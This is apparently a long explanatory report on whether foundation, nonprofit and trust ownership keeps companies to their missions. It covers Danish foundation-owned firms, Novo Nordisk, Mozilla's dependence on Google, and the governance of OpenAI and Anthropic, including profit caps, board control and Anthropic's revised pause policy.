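| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All other companies | Other large companies | Family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Executives leaving per company each year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer |
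| Odds of closing or disappearing in a merger | 36% lower | 58% lower | no clear difference |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

The most notable difference is that foundation-owned companies rely less on debt, which makes them better able to survive a bad year. The difference in long-term behaviour is tiny compared with the average score of about 0.46, and it came mostly from how the companies financed themselves. The employee part of the index showed no significant effect of foundation ownership in any comparison. An earlier paper by Christa Børsting and Steen Thomsen had described foundation-owned companies as more stable employers, so the evidence on staff is mixed.

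In the best-known result, Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive more than 40 years, compared with 10% of others. Much of this gap could be a selection effect, because founders usually give a foundation a company that is already established. Suppose half of all companies fail in their first 20 years and half of the rest fail in the next 20, whoever owns them. A new company then has a 25% chance of reaching 40, but one that a founder gives to a foundation at age 20 has a 50% chance. Foundation ownership would appear to double survival without having any effect. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that selection explains part of their result.

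Comparing foundation-owned companies with family companies is more useful, since both usually have a committed owner. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership and more capital, but they were not clearly less likely to close or disappear in a merger, so having a patient owner may matter more than whether that owner is a charity.

Foundation-owned companies do not seem to be less profitable than others. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, Thomsen (1996) found that among Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992, the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest, even though their controlling owners could not keep the profits for themselves. But founders may be more likely to endow a foundation with a strong company than with a weak one, and a list of the largest companies leaves out those that shrank or failed. The result is therefore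 good evidence that foundation-owned companies can succeed commercially, but much weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes their success.

Nine foundations that own businesses, including the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, helped fund the 2018 study. The published article omitted this, and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added it a year later in *Corrigendum*. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, and they reported several results unflattering to their funders. Still, more work by researchers without such funding would be welcome. In their review *Enterprise Foundations*, Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) describe the literature on these owners as limited but growing.

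None of the Danish comparisons measures whether a company with a social purpose sacrifices more profit for that purpose when a foundation owns it. Low debt and long survival don't show this, because an owner who cared only about money would want them too. Researchers could look for such sacrifices by following prices, wages or access to products at companies before and after founders gave them to foundations.

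### Novo Nordisk's new board

Foundations can also be demanding owners. In the 2018 study, after a year of losses, executives were more likely to leave foundation-owned companies than family-owned ones. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a foundation's board can dismiss a manager more easily than a family can dismiss a relative.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation provided a much larger example in 2025. Through a holding company, it has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. The company had lost ground to the American drugmaker Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. It replaced its chief executive over the summer and announced in September that it would cut 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs.

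The foundation also wanted faster change on the board. The directors proposed adding some new members and keeping some existing ones for continuity, but the foundation insisted on a broader replacement. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced they would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates in November, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company too.

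The foundation acted mainly on commercial grounds, but that does not make this a case of mission drift. Its charter requires it to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies as well as to support science and humanitarian causes. Profits from the companies also pay for its grants, so if the foundation let its main company decline, it could fail at both purposes.

The Hershey Trust used its power in a similar way in 2007, when it replaced several of the chocolate company's directors soon after the restructuring plan and the chief executive's resignation. Charitable owners in both countries kept control while pressing for better business results. Employees who want a foundation to protect them from job cuts, or patients who want it to accept lower prices, need a charter that includes those aims and a board willing to pay for them.

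## Has nonprofit ownership kept Mozilla to its mission?

Mozilla has largely kept to its mission, but far fewer people now use Firefox, the web browser through which it pursues that mission. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation still owns the company that makes Firefox, and that company still turns down money to protect its users' privacy. But most of the company's income comes from Google, which makes a rival browser, and since 2025 Mozilla has been asking American courts to let Google keep paying it.

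The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation share ownership of their companies with ordinary investors. Mozilla has no investors, so its history shows what a dominant customer can do to a mission when there is no pressure from shareholders.

### One owner and ten principles

Former engineers at Netscape, an early browser company, led the group that set up the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. The foundation launched Firefox the next year, when Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a monopoly, as Mozilla (2025) recounted in a court brief. In 2005 it moved its commercial work into a subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, because US tax law limits how much business a charity can do itself. The corporation pays tax and can sign contracts with search engines like any other company.

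The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation's shares, and when it created the company it ruled out outside shareholders, stock options and a stock market listing. A hostile bidder therefore cannot buy up shares, and employees have no stock to profit from in a sale. The foundation itself could still sell the company, as other charities have sold hospitals and insurers.

Mozilla sets out its purpose in a Manifesto of ten principles, which include keeping the internet open to everyone, treating privacy and security as fundamental, and balancing commercial profit with public benefit. These principles are broad, and Firefox's users have no right to sue over them.

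The foundation's own charitable work is small. In 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from its companies and $7.8 million in donations and grants, according to Mozilla. The royalties were less than 4% of what the group earned from its search partners that year. Mozilla is therefore an integrated hybrid, whose mission depends mainly on how the company builds and runs Firefox.

### Richer, with fewer users

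Firefox sends searches to Google unless the user has chosen another search engine, and Google pays Mozilla a share of the advertising revenue. The group's accounts record this money as royalties, along with smaller sums from other search engines. The figures below come from the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* and its later accounts.

| | Royalties | Net assets at year end |
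|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $306 million | $255 million |
| 2014 | $323 million | $267 million |
| 2021 | $528 million | $1,054 million |
| 2022 | $510 million | $1,198 million |
| 2023 | $495 million | $1,336 million |

Royalties made up about 98% of Mozilla's revenue in 2014. They still made up 88% of operating revenue in 2023, after years of attempts to earn money from subscriptions and advertising. The Mozilla Foundation's accounts show that those two sources brought in $65 million in 2023, down from $76 million in 2022.

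Over the same period Firefox lost most of its market share. At its peak it had 32% of the US desktop market. Worldwide, its share fell from nearly 30% in 2009 to between 2.5% and 6%, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*. Estimates that include phones are lower, because Apple and Google install their own browsers on the phones they supply or license. For a decade Mozilla had grown wealthier while becoming less popular, though Firefox still had more than 200 million monthly users in 2025.

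Fortune (2024) noted that Mozilla could be criticized for not doing enough with Google's money to make Firefox stand out. Mozilla's accounts give this some support. Its net assets grew by $493 million between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, equal to about a third of its royalties for those three years, although part of the growth came from investment gains. Mozilla could have spent more of this on the browser. But it earns nearly nine-tenths of its income from one kind of contract, so it has good reason to save in case it loses that contract.

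### What Mozilla has refused to do for money

Firefox blocks many of the trackers that follow people from one website to another, and Apple has said publicly that Mozilla's anti-tracking policy inspired its own. This is good evidence that Mozilla has influenced other companies, but weaker evidence that it has given up income for its mission. The search advertising that funds Mozilla depends mainly on the words a person has just typed, so blocking trackers hurts other advertising companies more than it hurts Mozilla.

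Ad blockers are a better test, because they can hide the search ads that pay Mozilla. When Google changed Chrome's extension rules in a way that disabled the most powerful blockers, Firefox kept supporting them. In December 2025 Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, told The Verge that stopping ad blockers in Firefox might bring in another $150 million, but that he didn't want to do it because it would be off-mission. Some users were alarmed that he had an estimate at all. The figure was rough, but it equals about 30% of the group's 2023 royalties, and a company with outside shareholders would have found that much money very hard to turn down.

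Mozilla has also criticized Google despite receiving income from it. Mozilla has published research on harmful recommendations on YouTube and on misleading privacy labels in Google's app store. In 2023 it opposed a Google proposal that would have let websites check whether a visitor's device and software were approved. Google later dropped the proposal.

Mozilla's most expensive commitment is probably its browser engine, Gecko, the code that turns a web page's instructions into the text and pictures on the screen. Microsoft gave up its own engine and rebuilt its browser on Google's, which left Gecko as the only major alternative to the engines that Apple and Google control. Owning an engine helps Mozilla influence technical standards, and Mozilla led the drafting of TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts connections to websites.

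That influence depends on having enough users. In 2014, Mozilla accepted a new standard it disliked, which let video companies run copy-protection software inside browsers. It did so because the other large browsers had adopted the standard, and people who couldn't watch films in Firefox would have switched. Someone who cared only about an open web might have made the same choice, since Firefox would have lost users by refusing and the standard would have gone ahead anyway.

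### Could Firefox leave Google?

Mozilla's largest compromise on privacy is making Google the default search engine, which sends hundreds of millions of people to an advertising company unless they change a setting. Mozilla defends the choice by saying that users want Google, and it has tried a different default.

In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine for Firefox in the United States, partly to encourage competition in search. Yahoo reportedly guaranteed it $375 million a year. Users complained, many changed the setting back, and some left Firefox. Mozilla ended the agreement in 2017, after Verizon bought Yahoo, and returned to Google. According to a later internal document, the risk Mozilla took in 2014 had harmed Firefox and left Mozilla weaker.

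Mozilla also ran an experiment in 2021 and 2022 that switched some users' default search engine to Microsoft's Bing. About 35.5% of them changed it again, most to Google, and nearly two-thirds of those who changed did so on the first day. The other 64.5% kept Bing, but they accounted for a much smaller share of searches and ad clicks than the people who went back to Google. The result gives some support to both sides of the argument over defaults, because most people kept the default, but the heaviest searchers, from whom Mozilla earns most, cared enough to change it.

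Mozilla had an interest in showing that it could not manage without Google, particularly as the government had already sued Google when Mozilla ran the Bing test. The Yahoo years are stronger evidence, because Mozilla put its own browser at risk.

### Layoffs, advertising and AI

In August 2020 the Mozilla Corporation laid off about 250 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, after cutting about 70 jobs in January. Mitchell Baker, then its chief executive, blamed the pandemic's effect on revenue and said Mozilla had to concentrate on products that could earn money. The cuts affected work central to the mission, including security work and research on Servo, a new browser engine.

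Mozilla could have afforded to keep the 250 employees it laid off. If each cost $200,000 a year, together they would have cost $50 million a year, and the group ended 2020 with $843 million in net assets. Baker could not have known how quickly revenue would recover, but the reserves existed for such emergencies. Servo and the programming language Rust, which Mozilla had also developed, later moved to independent foundations, so some of the work survived outside Mozilla.

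Baker's pay rose from about $3 million in 2020 to $6.9 million in 2022, according to Mozilla's tax filings. She had earlier defended a lower figure as a large discount on what other technology companies paid. The increase was tiny compared with the group's income, but it fits Glaeser's prediction that surplus in a weakly supervised nonprofit will benefit the people who run it.

The foundation's cuts in November 2024 are a clearer sign of weakening. TechCrunch reported that the foundation laid off 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division. The foundation said it wanted to work more flexibly and would continue advocacy in other ways. Advocacy was among the parts of Mozilla's work least likely to earn money, and the group had more than $1.3 billion in net assets when the division closed. The Mozilla Corporation still takes public positions. In April 2026 it joined EFF's *Brief of Amici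 Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which supported the AI company Perplexity in a dispute with Amazon. But a browser company has a commercial interest in such cases, and the foundation's campaigners could take up issues where the company has none.

Mozilla also moved further into advertising in 2024, when it bought Anonym, a firm founded by former Meta executives that measures how well ads work without giving advertising platforms data on individual users. Mozilla argued that advertising will continue to pay for much of the web, so somebody should make it less intrusive. It also said that its privacy rules limit what it can earn from advertising. This is a reasonable way to pursue the mission if the technology works. But weeks after the purchase, Firefox began testing a related measurement system that was switched on by default, and the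 privacy group noyb filed a complaint because Mozilla had not asked users first. Mozilla said the test was limited and protected people's identities, though it admitted it should have consulted more widely. The default was a lapse for an organization that campaigns for users' control over their data.

In February 2025, Mozilla introduced terms of use for Firefox that seemed to give it a broad license over anything people typed into the browser, and it removed a promise never to sell their data. After an outcry, it narrowed the license within days. Mozilla said the promise was no longer safe to make because some laws define "sale" very broadly, and it shared some data with advertising partners after removing identifying details or combining it with other people's. The dispute was therefore partly about wording, and the new terms did more to reveal Mozilla's conduct than to change it. Users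 still had reason to be annoyed, because the old promise suggested a simpler business than Mozilla's had become.

Enzor-DeMeo announced in December 2025 that Firefox would become an AI browser. Mozilla acknowledged that some of its users hated AI, but argued that the largest technology companies would control it unless others built alternatives. Mozilla also had a commercial reason, because chatbots that answer questions directly could reduce the searches that fund Firefox. In February 2026 Mozilla added a setting that turns off all AI features. As long as that setting works, the features look more like adaptation than drift, though the engineers building them could have been improving Gecko.

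### Taking sides on its own income

The US government and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over its payments to browser and phone makers, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The plaintiffs then asked him to ban nearly all such payments for ten years.

Mozilla told the judge that a ban on Google's payments to browsers would eliminate about 85% of Mozilla's annual US revenue and could force it to give up its browser engine, Gecko. Its May 2025 brief supported neither side and asked for an exemption for independent browsers. Those browsers' agreements with Google supplied only 2.3% of Google's US search traffic, and the plaintiffs' own economist had estimated that a ban on paying them would move 0.6% of the market away from Google. On these figures, an exemption would have preserved a competing browser engine with little harm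 to competition in search. Mozilla also backed Google's position on allowing multi-year agreements, according to MLex's *Mozilla backs Google on multi-year agreements remedy in US search monopoly case*.

In September 2025 Mehta imposed a six-year ban on exclusive contracts but let Google continue paying to be the default search engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he feared a ban on payments would harm phone makers and small browsers. Mozilla therefore kept its main source of income, but it lost the security of a long contract because he limited the agreements to a year.

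Both sides appealed. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Mehta should first have decided what would restore competition in search. It says a judge may consider the harm to companies like Mozilla only when choosing among remedies that would work. The brief notes that Mehta himself thought a ban could bring "a much-needed thaw". But it also accepts that a partial ban might be effective, which leaves some room for the exemption Mozilla wanted.

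Mozilla replied in August 2026 that it might have to leave the browser market if the payments stopped. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026) reports that Mozilla still took no side on the rest of the case. But this time it went beyond asking for an exemption and told the court that Mehta's remedies had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct", according to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). Those remedies also let Google keep paying Apple and Samsung, whose customers matter far more to competition in search than Firefox's do.

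Mozilla's position isn't good evidence of what its mission requires, because Mozilla could hardly have afforded to reach the opposite conclusion. The view may still be honest, and it is natural to defend a helpful ruling on appeal. A supporter of an open internet could also conclude that losing Gecko would be worse than leaving Google's payments in place. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google uses Mozilla's choice in its own appeal, arguing that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine.

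The government and Google asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Until the court rules, Google can keep paying Mozilla.

### Pressure from a customer

The browser company Opera is a rough comparison because it also relies on payments from Google but has had outside shareholders. Opera gave up its own engine for Google's in 2013, and its owners sold the browser to a group of Chinese investors in 2016. In 2020 a short seller accused it of running predatory loan apps in Africa and India, which Opera denied. In an internal strategy paper, Mozilla examined Opera's advertising income and noted concerns about data privacy. Mozilla has kept its own engine and its nonprofit owner. One pair of companies cannot show that ownership made the difference, especially since Firefox had many more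 users to begin with, but the contrast is what we would expect if a nonprofit owner protects expensive commitments.

Nonprofit ownership has done less to protect Mozilla from the influence of Google, its best customer. That influence has been indirect. Mozilla depends on Google's payments, so it cannot easily choose a more private default search engine or support a ban on such payments. There is no public sign that Google has told Mozilla how to build Firefox, and Mozilla says their agreement does not restrict it from promoting other search engines. Mozilla's attempts to become less dependent on Google create other risks, since advertising is the most obvious other way for a free browser to earn money.

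So far Mozilla's main problem is lost influence. It still builds a relatively private browser, and it hasn't sold people's browsing histories or replaced Gecko with Google's engine to save money, as it might have if it had abandoned its mission. But each time Firefox's share falls, website developers have less reason to make their sites work in it, and sites that work badly drive away more users. The foundation can't make people choose Firefox, even though it can refuse to sell the company.

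A payment ban would test the foundation's priorities more severely than anything has so far. Mozilla has about $1.4 billion in reserves, nearly three times its royalties for 2023. It could use that money to maintain its browser engine, Gecko, while it looked for other income, or it could give up Gecko and put the money into AI products that might earn more.

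## What has happened to the missions of AI developers so far?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each weakened or dropped a commitment meant to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally if safety measures fell behind, and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status after little more than a year. A charity still appoints OpenAI's board and a trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, but xAI has no comparable protection.

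Mozilla could do without shareholders because a browser is fairly cheap to build, but the most advanced AI models are expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the money the company had raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic defend most of their changes by arguing that a developer that cannot raise enough money will fall behind and leave less careful rivals to shape the technology. Someone who cared only about the mission could believe this. But the same argument would justify almost any concession to investors, so it matters what each company gave up and what it kept.

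### OpenAI's board and its profit cap

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and to share their research widely. It had no investors who could take a profit or vote the directors out.

By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations would never pay for the computers and staff it needed. It set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for those in the first round. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and about $13 billion in all by 2023.

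Critics said that capping returns at 100 times the investment was hardly a limit, since very few investments ever earn that much. OpenAI replied that advanced AI might be one of the few, and that the public should then get the excess. The cap cost investors little unless OpenAI became as valuable as its founders thought possible.

The nonprofit's board also kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on November 17, 2023, it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

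People still disagree about why the board acted. Fortune describes safety concerns as part of the reason, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Whatever the reason, the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. They had no shares to lose, but the laboratory could not have pursued its mission without its staff. Critics concluded that employees and investors had the real power. Altman's supporters thought that a few directors had nearly destroyed a successful organization without explaining themselves, and that the staff had saved it.

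In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. Outsiders can't check this without figures on how much computing power those teams devoted to safety before and after the change, which OpenAI has not published.

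### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. Its investors were pressing for a simpler structure, and SoftBank had the right to cut a planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

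The final version took effect that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company's shares and kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. OpenAI abolished the profit caps, which would have given the nonprofit any profits above a set limit. To use invented numbers, if investors had put in $50 billion and their returns were capped at ten times that, the nonprofit would have received everything beyond the first $500 billion.

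| Total value of the business | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the charity does better under the new terms if the business is worth less than about $676 billion, and worse if it is worth more. The true break-even value could be quite different, because the real caps varied between investors, new share issues could dilute the foundation's 26%, and the foundation will get additional shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the example shows why both sides had a case. OpenAI said it had created one of the richest charities in the world, with a stake already valued at about $130 billion. Critics replied that the charity had sold its claim on the enormous profits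 the founders had designed the caps to capture.

The foundation's control is also stronger in some respects than the usual PBC duty to balance profit against other interests. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. Stokel-Walker explains that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The 2023 board had no such specific power and had to fire the chief executive instead.

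The committee has to be willing to use it. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", but she still thought the settlement protected the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals.

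### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax return. OpenAI's description has become much shorter:

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world build safe AI, and to share its plans and capabilities openly |
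| 2018 | Dropped the promise of openness |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had previously wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022 and 2023 | Aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", still unconstrained by financial return |
| 2024 | Aimed "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The 2024 version, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, mentions neither safety nor freedom from financial pressure. Alnoor Ebrahim, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on governing hybrids, was among those who pointed out that the word "safely" was missing and saw the omission as a sign of changed priorities.

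The wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had used nearly the same short sentence in its public charter since 2018, and "safely" had been in its tax returns for only two years. The tax returns were a poor guide to OpenAI's finances even before the last change, since they continued to describe it as unconstrained by financial return for four years after it first took investors' money.

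The loss of openness matters more, because OpenAI's conduct changed too. In 2023, it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, design or training data, citing competition and safety. Critics see this as the clearest break with the original promise. OpenAI points to a January 2016 email in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. Musk replied, "Yup." The email supports OpenAI's claim that its leaders planned the change early, but donors and the public had heard only the promise to share.

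Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a share offering in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

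### Anthropic's trust

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to take safety more seriously. They made it a PBC with the purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Anthropic did not think that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough to keep it to its mission. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) points out that a PBC's directors still answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore gave a special class of stock, Class T, to a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The stock has no economic value but lets the trust elect some of the directors, rising to a majority within four years. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

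Anthropic wanted the trust to make directors feel answerable to somebody other than investors when a decision could have extreme consequences, such as whether to release a model before checking it for catastrophic risks. It did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business. It called the arrangement an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

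Many details of Anthropic's trust stayed private for years. In October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that an unpublished voting agreement might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

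### Who controls Anthropic's board?

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. NPR reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Many reports accordingly gave the trust four of the seven seats. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains why the fourth is different:

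| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

Ortutay expects the founders to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a listed company's board candidates, but exempts companies with a controlling owner. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption, and that Anthropic has used it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

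Decisions by the full seven-member board take four votes. The trust and the founders can each be sure of choosing three directors, so neither has a majority without the seventh. Suppose the trustees believe management is about to release a dangerous model. They cannot order it to stop, because the prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their three directors could ask the board to stop the release, but they would lose by four votes to three if the seventh director sided with management. Replacing its own three directors would still leave the trust with only three votes, and to replace the seventh it would need the consent of a committee that the founders probably control.

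The founders have a similar problem if the seventh director votes against them, because only the trust can nominate a successor. Once appointed, this director may be the hardest for either side to remove. But a vacancy could help the founders. The chief executive broke ties on the board under the charter in force shortly before the listing, according to loops. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote in a tie while the seventh seat was empty, so the founders would have less reason to fill it quickly. One of the trust's seats had already been empty for about five months by October.

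The trust seems to have lost some power in the listing. loops counted four directors whom the trust had elected before the listing, and it did not mention a committee's consent. However, the unpublished agreement may have contained a similar condition.

Anthropic's founders gained power through their single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many shares the company issues to others. They can give away nearly all their ordinary stock without losing this control (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiration date.

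Anthropic defends founder control as a way to protect the mission from the stock market. The draft prospectus described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned investors that the company's decisions might reduce the value of their shares, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. The defense is convincing about outside investors, because nobody can buy up Anthropic's shares and abolish its purpose, as a buyer could at most listed PBCs. But founder control doesn't protect the mission from the founders themselves, which the trust was meant to do.

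The founders can also get rid of the trust, but only if all seven agree and a majority of the votes support them, NPR reports. One founder who still believed in the trust could therefore save it. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Both groups would lose a lot of money if a delay hurt the share price, because each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing and employees together held about $232 billion.

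Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which reduces what they stand to gain. The company has also put about 5% of its shares into a fund that will donate to charities and may help people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. Neither step gives anyone outside the company a say in its safety decisions.

Trustees hold no Anthropic stock, but one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee, and he no longer has a vote. If such moves became common, trustees might hesitate to oppose a possible future employer. His former colleagues include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national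 security think tank. They have the stature to resist management, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks better suited to overseeing good governance than to judging AI safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known safety commitment in a company policy, not in its charter. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy listing the safeguards it would need before it built more powerful models. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic as writing that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Employees reportedly told one critic that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast when he sailed past the sirens.

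In February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause development. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. Anthropic said it would consider a delay if it believed that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a plan for improving safety.

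Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most capable systems. It also said that some safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state, might be more than any single company could provide, and that governments had shown less interest in regulation than it had hoped for in 2023. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

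Critics answered that Anthropic had known about competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters only if it holds when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that loss was growing steeply. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts this pattern for an organization that commits itself when it is poor. But Anthropic's argument does not depend on profit, since a charity with no investors could also conclude that pausing alone would do more harm than good. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how rivals and governments would respond, which nobody knows.

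The trust had chosen about half of Anthropic's directors when the board approved the new policy. There is no public sign that the trustees objected. They may have found the company's reasons persuasive or been reluctant to oppose it. Outsiders cannot tell which without published minutes or reasons from the trustees.

In the same week, Anthropic accepted harm to its business to keep a different principle. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic has also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and it does not make image or video generators. It made the second choice to save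 computing power for research and safety, according to the prospectus as quoted by Ya Libnan. That choice is weaker evidence, since a company short of computing power might make it for commercial reasons.

NPR reports that some critics question whether Anthropic can keep to its mission as a listed company. In Ortutay's article, Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked whether competition, including from open-source Chinese models, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their models' guardrails.

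Anthropic's prospectus gives these doubts some support. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company's central business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In his reading, Anthropic offers to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, though it would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless.

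At the Nasdaq ceremony on November 19, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", NPR reported. He argued that the money from the listing made this easier. In a September essay, he had described Anthropic's approach as a middle way between recklessness and leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. His assurance at Nasdaq sounds close to the promise the company had withdrawn nine months earlier, but it was a chief executive's statement, which he can interpret as he likes.

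### xAI's benefit status

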